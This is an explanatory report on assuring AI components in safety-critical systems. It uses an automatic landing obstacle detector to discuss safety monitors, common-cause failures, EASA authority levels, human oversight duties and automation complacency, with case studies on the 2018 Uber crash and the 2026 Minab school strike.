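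A simple monitor might track the model's confidence and call for a go-around when it is low. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes a vision-based landing system that combines uncertainty estimates with consistency checks borrowed from satellite navigation. Uncertainty estimates are useful, but *GURU* (2026) cites evidence that they get worse when inputs differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. A model that has learned to look for flashing beacons might report with high confidence that a runway with an unlit truck on it is clear.

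Geometry provides a better check for some tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) mentions earlier work that tests whether the runway points a network has located are consistent with one another. Because a runway has a known shape, a misplaced corner doesn't fit with the other points. This kind of check would not catch a missed obstacle, since obstacles can have almost any shape and position.

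The remaining option is to check the runway with a sensor other than the camera. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design for driverless cars, Perception Simplex, whose monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm processes the measurements, and engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The car limits its speed so that it can always stop in time.

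This is progress on a task that many engineers thought required machine learning, but the guarantee weakens with distance. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the monitor would be certain to detect an object 0.7 metres tall at 50 metres. At 1,050 metres, it could guarantee detection only of objects at least 10.7 metres tall, which is much taller than a fuel truck. An airliner on approach cannot compensate by slowing down, as a car can.

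### When the detector and the monitor fail together

The transponder system that the developers considered instead of the camera would have enough range. If it also tracked aircraft, it could serve as a monitor and signal a go-around when the camera model missed a truck or a plane.

Suppose the model misses 1 in 1,000 occupied runways, ten times the limit, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those. If the two fail independently, the pair misses

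1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

That is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 10% of the model's misses have a cause that also defeats the monitor. A truck that has lost electrical power, for example, has neither a flashing beacon nor a working transponder. The monitor catches none of these and 99% of the rest, so the pair misses

1/1,000 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 1 in 9,200, which fails the requirement. A single cause that makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together is a common-cause failure. Improving the monitor elsewhere would hardly help. Even if it caught every other obstacle, the shared cause alone would produce 1 miss in 10,000, and the aid must do better than that. The developers have to find the shared cause and remove it, for instance by giving each transponder its own battery.

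Two copies of the same model would be much worse, because they would give the same answer to the same picture. According to *GURU*, experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants suggests that the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is diversity, which means building the safeguards differently so that they are less likely to share a fault. Diversity has to extend to the conditions of use. Two learned detectors from different companies may both fail in low sun, and both may have learned from photographs of trucks with beacons.

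The same caution applies to the main proposal of Bansal and colleagues, which is to let the safety layer use a learned lane detector to avoid needless emergency stops. Safety standards normally forbid this. They analyse the risk with a graph of how faults pass from one function to another, and treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither depends on the other's output. But both functions use the same sensor inputs, so glare could make both fail.

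Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate independence. The figures for the runway aid support their argument. If the two safeguards failed independently, the developers could support the two separate limits with about 3,000 and 300 clean trials. Without that assumption, they have to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10 of the cases the model actually misses. The monitor would have to catch 29 such cases out of 29. At one miss per 1,000 occupied runways, collecting them would take about 29,000 occupied runways, nearly as many as the 30,000 needed to test the aid as a whole. A monitor therefore reduces testing only if engineers have some other reason, such as a physical one, to believe that it fails in different circumstances from the model.

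### Trusting the parts engineers understand

Bloomfield and Rushby surround an untrusted model with checks that engineers understand, an approach they call the "dependability perspective". Engineers who take the opposite "trustworthiness" perspective try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, through its data, training and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby see these as the ends of a spectrum and favour the dependability end, because conventional methods can then support the most important claims.

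Whether this works depends on where the monitor gets its information. The main arrangements they compare would look like this for an automatic landing:

| Safeguard added to the camera model | What it can catch | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software that checks the landing against the model's report | A bad decision based on a correct report | The model reports an occupied runway as clear |
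| A second learned detector with its own sensor | Mistakes that only one detector makes | Conditions that are hard for both |
| A conventional monitor with its own sensor | Any missed obstacle that the sensor can detect | Obstacles that the sensor cannot detect |
| The second detector and the conventional monitor together | The same obstacles, with fewer last-minute interventions | Obstacles that all of them miss |

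Bloomfield and Rushby consider only the last two capable of strong assurance, since both include a conventional monitor that doesn't rely on learned perception. They take the last one from nuclear plants, which have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to the highest level. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because its purpose is to make emergency shutdowns rare.

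More sensors don't help if the system combines their data badly. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar did so several times. But the system kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path. A simpler monitor that checked only whether something solid was in the way would not have needed to classify her.

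### The objection that perception has no simple fallback

The strongest example for the dependability perspective is the drone in its block of airspace, where a conventional system can measure everything that matters. Critics can reply that most learned components are used because no conventional system can do the job. An airline would need a camera model to find obstacles on a runway only if simple software couldn't reliably find them all, and in that case the software wouldn't be an adequate monitor.

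Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They describe a choice between conventional monitors that are crude and learned ones that engineers cannot assure. Automatic emergency braking, for example, mainly addresses rear-end collisions, while one American study sorted car accidents into 37 categories. They reply that this variety may matter less at the last second, because a car can do little except brake or swerve. The reply is more convincing for a landing, where a go-around is the right response to every kind of obstacle, but the monitor still has to detect the obstacle.

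Crude monitors also cause false alarms. Suppose the transponder monitor wrongly triggers a go-around on 1 approach in 1,000, perhaps because a truck is parked near the runway's edge. The fleet would then make 1,000 unnecessary go-arounds a year. The camera model would miss an occupied runway only once in ten years, so there would be about 10,000 false alarms for each collision risk the monitor removed. Go-arounds are themselves risky, and crews who had seen hundreds of false alarms might start overriding the system.

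Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional monitors, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, with a simple detector to select the right one. Designers can also change the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic, and a good airport fence reduces the number of deer on the runway.

A conventional monitor rarely covers everything, as the objection says, but partial cover still reduces the testing needed. Suppose people, animals and vehicles without power account for 10% of occupied runways, and the transponder monitor misses 1 in 100 of the other obstacles that the model misses. If the model misses 1 in 1,000 of those other obstacles, the aid meets its limit as long as the model misses fewer than about 1 in 1,100 of the people, animals and vehicles without power. The developers would need about 3,300 trials without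 a miss for this group and 3,000 for the rest, instead of 30,000 overall. They would also have to defend the claim that low sun and haze, which make trucks hard to see, don't affect transponders. Engineers can check that claim with physics and conventional tests, but for the deer they have only the camera model and its test results.

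## How should tasks and authority be divided between people and AI?

The runway aid's safety depends partly on the crew, because a pilot who looks out of the window may see the deer that the camera model misses. What the crew can contribute depends on the tasks the designers leave to them. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which tasks and how much authority to give to people and to machines.

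### From a list of strengths to four stages

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and several colleagues listed what people and machines each did better. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines responded faster, applied force more smoothly, and were better at routine tasks, calculation and handling many operations at once. A designer could then give each task to whichever did it better.

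Such a list goes out of date. In 1951 it put perceiving patterns of light on the human side, but the runway aid's camera model does that now. The list also doesn't settle who should have the final say. Even if the model detected trucks in haze better than any pilot, the airline might want a pilot to weigh its warning against low fuel or other traffic. Fitts and colleagues urged caution about assuming that people could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down.

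*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which EASA later drew on for its own levels, divides tasks more finely, into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions, the scale runs from 1, where the machine gives no help, to 10, where it acts and ignores the person. At level 4 the machine suggests one option, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. The paper recommends judging a proposed level first by its effects on people, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

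The camera and its model carry out the first two stages in any version of the runway aid. How the other two are assigned affects how far away the model must detect an obstacle. In the automatic landing, confirming an obstacle and climbing clear took 15 seconds at 70 metres a second. If a pilot needs another 5 seconds to hear a warning, look up and decide, the model must detect the obstacle 350 metres farther away.

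| Who starts the go-around | Total time | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot, after a warning | 20 seconds | 1,400 metres |
| The system, unless the pilot vetoes it within 3 seconds | 18 seconds | 1,260 metres |
| The system, at once | 15 seconds | 1,050 metres |

A truck looks three-quarters as wide at 1,400 metres as at 1,050 metres, so an aid that leaves the decision to the pilot needs a sharper camera or a model that can recognise smaller images of obstacles.

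### Tasks that depend on one another

Critics object that designers can't move a task between people and machines without affecting the other tasks. Dekker and Woods made this argument in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), named mockingly after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A new machine changes the work that remains and creates new work. If the runway aid starts a go-around by itself, the crew still have to retract the flaps and landing gear, talk to the controller and check the fuel for another approach. They also have to find out why the aircraft is climbing, which they would have known if they had made the decision.

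Learned components make it harder to plan how to divide tasks. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of research needs for the US Air Force, warns that people may unexpectedly have to take on new tasks when a model performs poorly on unfamiliar data, and may also have to watch for attempts to deceive the model. The study describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists' accuracy under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The obstacles lay in the clinics' surroundings and working practices, so an accuracy test could not have revealed them, and the developers discovered them only when they went there.

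Other methods start from the dependencies. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues have engineers break the work into small tasks and list the abilities each requires. The engineers then rate whether each party can do the task alone, can do it unreliably, can only contribute, or can't help at all. Finally, they ask how the other party could assist. Each useful form of assistance leads to a requirement that the interface let one party observe, predict or direct what the other does.

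For the runway aid, both the pilot and the model can look for obstacles, and both will miss some. A warning that gives the obstacle's position would help the pilot check whether it is there. Only the pilot can ask the controller whether a truck is about to leave the runway, so if the aid can start a go-around, the pilot needs a way to act on the answer. A designer could miss both requirements by assigning obstacle detection to the camera and communication with the controller to the pilot.

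This is a sensible way to find requirements, but there is less evidence that it makes AI-enabled systems safer. The National Academies found that developers designing human-AI teams had made little use of established methods for fitting systems to their users. They called for research to develop and evaluate such methods, especially for conditions at or beyond the AI's limits.

### EASA's levels

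Regulators need categories they can apply before a system enters service. EASA's 2024 guidance sorts AI-based systems by how much authority they have, meaning the ability to make decisions without human approval.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person, using information from the AI | The person | The person has full authority |
| 1B, assistance | The person, with options or advice from the AI | The person | The person has full authority |
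| 2A, cooperation | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | The AI | The person can check every decision and stop every action |
| 2B, collaboration | Either, with some authority passing to the AI | Either | The person can stop every action |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | The person, for selected decisions, after an alert |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The AI | The AI | Nobody |

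The main difference between 2A and 2B is that designers fix the AI's tasks in advance at 2A, while at 2B the person and the AI can reassign tasks as they work. Reassigning tasks requires communication and a shared understanding of the situation. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that discusses strategy with a human pilot in ordinary language.

A system keeps one level for its whole life, set by the most authority it can ever have. An applicant who is unsure which of two levels applies should assume the higher one. EASA's September paper also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

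The 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2. The draft that EASA released in June 2026 extends to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for such systems. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system monitors the AI system instead. Delegated oversight closely resembles a safety monitor and would raise the same question about common-cause failures.

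### Classifying the runway aid twice

Suppose the first version of the aid only sounds a warning. If the warning is "runway occupied", the aid adds to what the pilot perceives, so it belongs at Level 1A. If the warning is "go around", the aid recommends an action, so it belongs at Level 1B, even if the camera and model are identical.

The second version starts a go-around by itself but lets the pilot cancel it, which makes it Level 2A. EASA uses the choice between landing and going around to illustrate the boundary between 1B and 2A. At Level 2A, the pilot must be able to monitor and override the system throughout. If the designers locked the controls for the first few seconds so that a startled pilot could not push the nose down, the aid would no longer meet that condition and would move towards 3A.

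| | Warning to the pilot | Automatic go-around |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The pilot decides and acts | The system decides and acts, and the pilot can cancel |
| Interface | A warning early enough for the pilot to look and decide | An announcement of the climb, a way to cancel it, and an explanation afterwards |
| Evidence needed besides the miss rate | Pilots notice the warning and respond within 5 seconds | Needless go-arounds are rare enough, and pilots can cancel one safely |

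Explanations are hard to time in the automatic version. EASA wants users informed before an action that affects the conduct of the flight, partly to avoid startling them, but it also says that an explanation during a time-critical event has no benefit. The designers could satisfy both points by having the aid announce "runway occupied, going around" as the climb begins and show the crew the picture of the obstacle once the aircraft is safely away. Training would have to supply the rest in advance, since pilots who know how the aid works need fewer words to interpret its behaviour.

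False alarms also matter much more when the go-around is automatic. Suppose the aid gives 1,000 false alarms a year, as many as the transponder monitor. If pilots can see that the runway is clear in nine of ten cases, they go around needlessly 100 times. An automatic system goes around all 1,000 times unless somebody cancels. To keep needless go-arounds at 100 a year without relying on cancellations, the developers have to reduce false alarms to 1 in 10,000 approaches.

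This evidence is far easier to collect than evidence about misses, because almost every approach is to a clear runway. By the 3/n rule, the developers need about 30,000 clear approaches without a false alarm, which the fleet flies in 11 days. They could run the aid silently and record when it would have started a go-around. But they would have to spread the approaches over the year, because 11 days in June would include no low winter sun.

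Developers need to test the cancel control separately with pilots. They would need about 300 simulator trials without a failure to show that pilots fail to cancel a wrong go-around in fewer than 1 case in 100. Even then, pilots who expect a test may react faster than they would on an ordinary flight.

The automatic version may also need a higher assurance level, because it could cause harm in a new way, by starting a climb at the wrong moment. EASA treats the AI level and the criticality of the function separately, so even an AI Level 1A system can be safety-critical. If the safety assessment put the go-around function at assurance Level A or B, EASA would not accept it for now, even though its guidance covers AI Level 2A.

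### Three ways of wording the duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, discusses two of the features behind this duty: constraints that the system cannot override, and guidance on when to intervene. It interprets "where appropriate" as a sign that lawmakers did not intend to force these features on every provider of a high-risk system.

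The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the place, the time and the kinds of target before activating a weapon, which could then select individual targets by itself.

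EASA's September paper, which is advice rather than law, says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and calls for a clear and workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Authorities should ask applicants whether the role planned for people is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

The duties therefore apply at different times. Article 14 concerns what an overseer can do while the system is running, whereas the US directive allows the decisive judgement to be made earlier. EASA's test is the most demanding for an engineer, because a system can have an override that nobody has a realistic chance to use. An automatic go-around with a cancel button would seem to provide the means of intervention that Article 14 describes, but it would fail EASA's test if the pilot had only one second to notice, understand and cancel a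 wrong climb.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The essay on its June draft describes both remote and delegated oversight as ways to satisfy Article 14. Delegated oversight fits the article's wording least well, because Article 14 requires oversight by people and a technical system would do the monitoring.

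techUK (2026), in a practitioner article for the British technology trade body, warns organisations against using the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to "launder accountability". People are part of a high-stakes system, it argues, and should not appear in the design as an external failsafe. For the runway aid, this means that the safety case needs evidence for every claim about the pilots, just as it does for the camera. Whether people do catch an AI component's mistakes is a matter for experiments, and none of the three texts can establish it.

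### Tracing failures between a person and an AI component

Failures can also arise in the exchange between a person and an AI component, even when each seems to work well alone. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such failures during design. It builds on work by LaMonica and colleagues, who drew the person and the machine as two linked loops. Each loop repeats the steps of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the two may run at different speeds.

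The method has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, then mark every point where one passes something to the other. They apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the list to the application, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. One asks whether people will use the output as the designer intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. The other covers the machine's output:

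- Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable answer?
- Bias: do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always produce the same answer?
- Stability: can a small change in the input change the answer a lot?
- Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report how confident it is?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operational design domain?

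Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented air traffic control aid that recommends changes to the order of landings. They took the scenario from a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In their analysis, the aid's recommendation might keep changing, or the controller might need too long to understand it. Controllers who met this problem repeatedly might start ignoring the aid, while others might accept its recommendations without understanding them. They traced the problem back to two possible causes, data near the edge of the domain and a ranking that changed after small changes in the input.

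The runway aid could have a similar stability problem, and tracing its effects leads to different requirements for the warning and automatic versions. If the score for a distant truck wavers between 0.49 and 0.51, a warning with a threshold of 0.50 will start and stop several times, and pilots may learn to ignore it. Designers can reduce this by starting the warning at 0.50 and stopping it only when the score falls below 0.40. In the automatic version, the same wavering could make the aircraft begin a climb, abandon it and begin again, so the designers would probably make the system continue any go-around until the pilot cancels it.

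The method is a useful set of prompts that analysts can apply before anyone trains a model. Larwood and colleagues present it as an addition to human factors and safety engineering, and they leave the tracing step to each team's judgement. Their example shows that analysts can use the questions to identify plausible hazards, but not that they would find more real hazards than with existing methods. Showing that would require comparing the methods on the same design.

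### Borrowing from the assurance of people

*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (July 2026) examines how much of organisations' experience of assuring people applies to AI. It compares assurance principles from three overlapping periods, which focused on people and organisations (about 1980 to 2000), software (about 2000 to 2020) and AI (since then). It derives 20 precepts from these principles, groups them into four quadrants of activities, responsibilities and critical questions, and arranges them in a spiral.

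Its most interesting finding is that some precepts for assuring people apply more directly to AI-enabled systems than to software. The study suggests that this may help explain why practitioners worry about losing accountability and effective oversight when AI enters a safety-critical system. A team that treats the AI purely as software may fail to ask questions it would have asked about a person, such as who supervises the work and who is accountable for it.

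An airline introduces a new pilot through examinations, supervised flights, limits on authority and repeated checks, without inspecting the pilot's brain. It could introduce the runway aid in a similar way, first running it silently, then letting it issue warnings, and only later letting it start a go-around. The comparison has limits, because examiners can assume that a person who recognises a truck with its beacon on will also recognise one with its beacon off, but the runway aid's developers could not assume this about their model.

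The researchers evaluated their mapping in a face-validity workshop, where a diverse group of experienced assurance practitioners judged whether it looked sound and relevant. The participants identified critical gaps in data governance, explainability and how people and autonomous systems work together. Participants in such a workshop can spot a missing topic or an implausible match, but they don't apply the 20 precepts to a system and observe the results, so the workshop cannot show that a project using the precepts would have fewer accidents.

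### A tool or a team member?

If methods for assuring people also suit AI, designers might reasonably think of an advanced system as a colleague. EASA predicted in its 2024 guidance that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". The case for this view is strongest when work changes too quickly for a fixed division of tasks. For example, a virtual co-pilot might manage speed while the human pilot controls the aircraft's attitude, then take over the radio when the pilot is busy. To do this well, it would need to communicate, keep track of the pilot's situation and question a bad plan. Designers who thought of it as a tool might not ask for those abilities.

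Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools under human control and give up the idea of machine teammates. Machines can't bear responsibility, so calling them teammates may obscure who answers for a mistake. It may also lead users to expect an understanding that the system lacks. EASA's guidance uses "situation representation" for the machine's equivalent of human situation awareness, to avoid personifying AI, and it keeps the human user accountable throughout Level 2.

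The dispute is partly about words, since both sides want systems that people can understand and direct. The disagreement that matters for assurance is over what counts as evidence of teamwork. Di Berardino (2026), in *When humans and agents form a collective*, proposes the useful rule that a property built into an AI component does not by itself establish the corresponding property of the team. For example, an AI co-pilot's ability to describe its plan in fluent English does not guarantee that it and the pilot share an understanding of the plan. Researchers have to observe the two working together over repeated tasks to find out whether they do.

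Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) observe in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that safety assurance often focuses narrowly on the technology and its overall performance figures, even though the system operates in a wider human and organisational setting. One remedy in the National Academies' study is to disturb a simulated task and measure how the people and machines respond before, during and after the disturbance. For a virtual co-pilot, that might mean making a sensor fail halfway through the descent and checking whether the pilot and co-pilot are still working to the same division of tasks.

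Flexible teamwork also increases the number of cases to test. If either the pilot or the AI can perform each of six tasks, there are 2^6 = 64 ways to divide the work and 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible changes from one division to another. A Level 2A design that fixes one division for each of three phases of flight has only three divisions and two planned changes. Tests of a Level 2B design must also include the human partner, because a handover that works with an experienced captain may confuse a new first officer.

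This favours treating AI as a tool unless the work requires tasks to move between people and the AI during use. The runway aid has one narrow job that negotiation with the pilot would not improve, so its developers can fix its authority in advance and test that arrangement. The developers of a virtual co-pilot may have good reasons to want a team member, but they would have to test the crew and the AI together, including when tasks pass between them.

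## Does human oversight catch the AI's mistakes?

People who supervise an AI component catch some of its mistakes. They tend to catch a smaller share as it becomes more reliable, because they have less reason to look and less practice at doing the job themselves. For example, a pilot whose runway aid has missed nothing for years may not notice a truck on the runway when the aid fails to detect it.

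### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. These usually include taking over when something has gone wrong, which is the rarest and hardest part of the job.

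Automation also weakens the manual skill and awareness of the process that people need for that task. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

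Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

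Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human monitor may have "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This partly applies to the runway aid. A pilot can check the aid on a clear day by looking out of the window, but in haze the camera may be able to detect a truck before the pilot can see it. If the aid then gives no warning, the pilot can't check whether it has missed something until the aircraft is much closer.

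### Experiments on attention and skill

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The decline is substantial, but they still caught about three in four, which is better than Bainbridge's word "impossible" suggests.

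People miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers detected about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they detected about 82%. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all the failures. Pilots on approach face the harder task of monitoring while also flying the aircraft and talking to the controller.

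There is also some evidence that people who use AI lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

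The most direct evidence on whether people catch an AI's mistakes comes from experiments that plant errors in its output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six scored about 73%, so the training evidently didn't fully protect them. In both experiments, however, the AI was wrong far more often than a safety-critical component should be, so the results don't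 show how people respond to very rare errors.

### When does the combination beat both?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

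People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reports that the combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

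Some arithmetic suggests why a better AI is harder to improve on. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that they spoil. The accuracy of the combination is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Suppose people correct half of an AI's wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their changes raise accuracy to 90.5%. If it is right 99% of the time, they lower accuracy to about 94.6%, because they spoil more answers than they correct. AI has improved greatly since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, so people may now be lowering accuracy on many decisions.

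A person and an AI together can be less accurate than the AI alone and still be safer, provided the person's interventions are mostly cautious. A pilot who overrides a correct answer by going around from a clear runway wastes fuel and takes a small risk, but correcting a wrong answer may prevent a collision.

### One true alert in eleven

Suppose the runway aid detects 99.9% of occupied runways and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 clear approaches. The runway is occupied on 1 approach in 10,000, so the chance that an alert is true is

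(0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.091

or about 1 in 11. In a year of 1,000,000 approaches, the fleet's pilots would hear about 100 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, and the aid would miss an occupied runway once every ten years.

A pilot who flies 250 approaches a year would hear an alert about once every four years and a true one about once every 40 years. Over a 30-year career, the pilot would hear about eight alerts, with a 47% chance that all of them were false. The runway would be occupied on only about 1 in 10 million of the approaches on which the aid stayed silent. Pilots would therefore learn from experience that alerts are usually wrong and that silence means the runway is clear.

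Both lessons are statistically accurate but dangerous. An alert raises the chance of an obstacle from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11, so a pilot who can't see that the runway is clear should go around, even though most alerts are false. If years of false alarms led pilots to dismiss just 1 in 20 true alerts, they would continue towards five occupied runways a year, fifty times as many as the aid would miss.

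Better detection would hardly help, since even an aid that never missed an obstacle would have only 1 true alert in 11. The developers have to reduce the false alarms:

| False alarms on clear approaches | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% |

The easiest way to do this is to raise the score at which the aid sounds, but the aid would then miss more obstacles. To improve both figures, the developers need a better model, a better camera or a second source of information.

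### The test driver in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 carried a human operator whose job was to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
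| 5.6 | The car's sensors first detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. But the car needed about two seconds to stop, so no operator could have stopped it in time once the system recognised the emergency. The operator could have prevented the crash only by seeing the pedestrian independently and braking earlier. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

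The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. The board concluded that "humans are very poor at this task", meaning watching automation for failures.

Uber had made the task harder by reducing the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and by switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The board's finding on supervision matters most for assurance, because Uber already had the cameras to check its assumption that operators would be attentive. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely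 reviewed the videos. Uber could have sampled those videos to estimate how often its operators looked away for too long to stop the car in time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Palantir's command software, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a Maven user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike.

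The firmest evidence comes from satellite images and a UN inquiry. The New York Times (2026) reviewed images showing that a fence had separated the school from a neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016, and that the site had since gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story in Ynetnews, reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and had not sufficiently verified their intelligence. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

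Most of what is publicly known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials. They told reporters that the target database still listed the school as a military site. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to a Chinese summary of US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's review also alleged overreliance on Palantir's software, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir disputes that this was its job, and a spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

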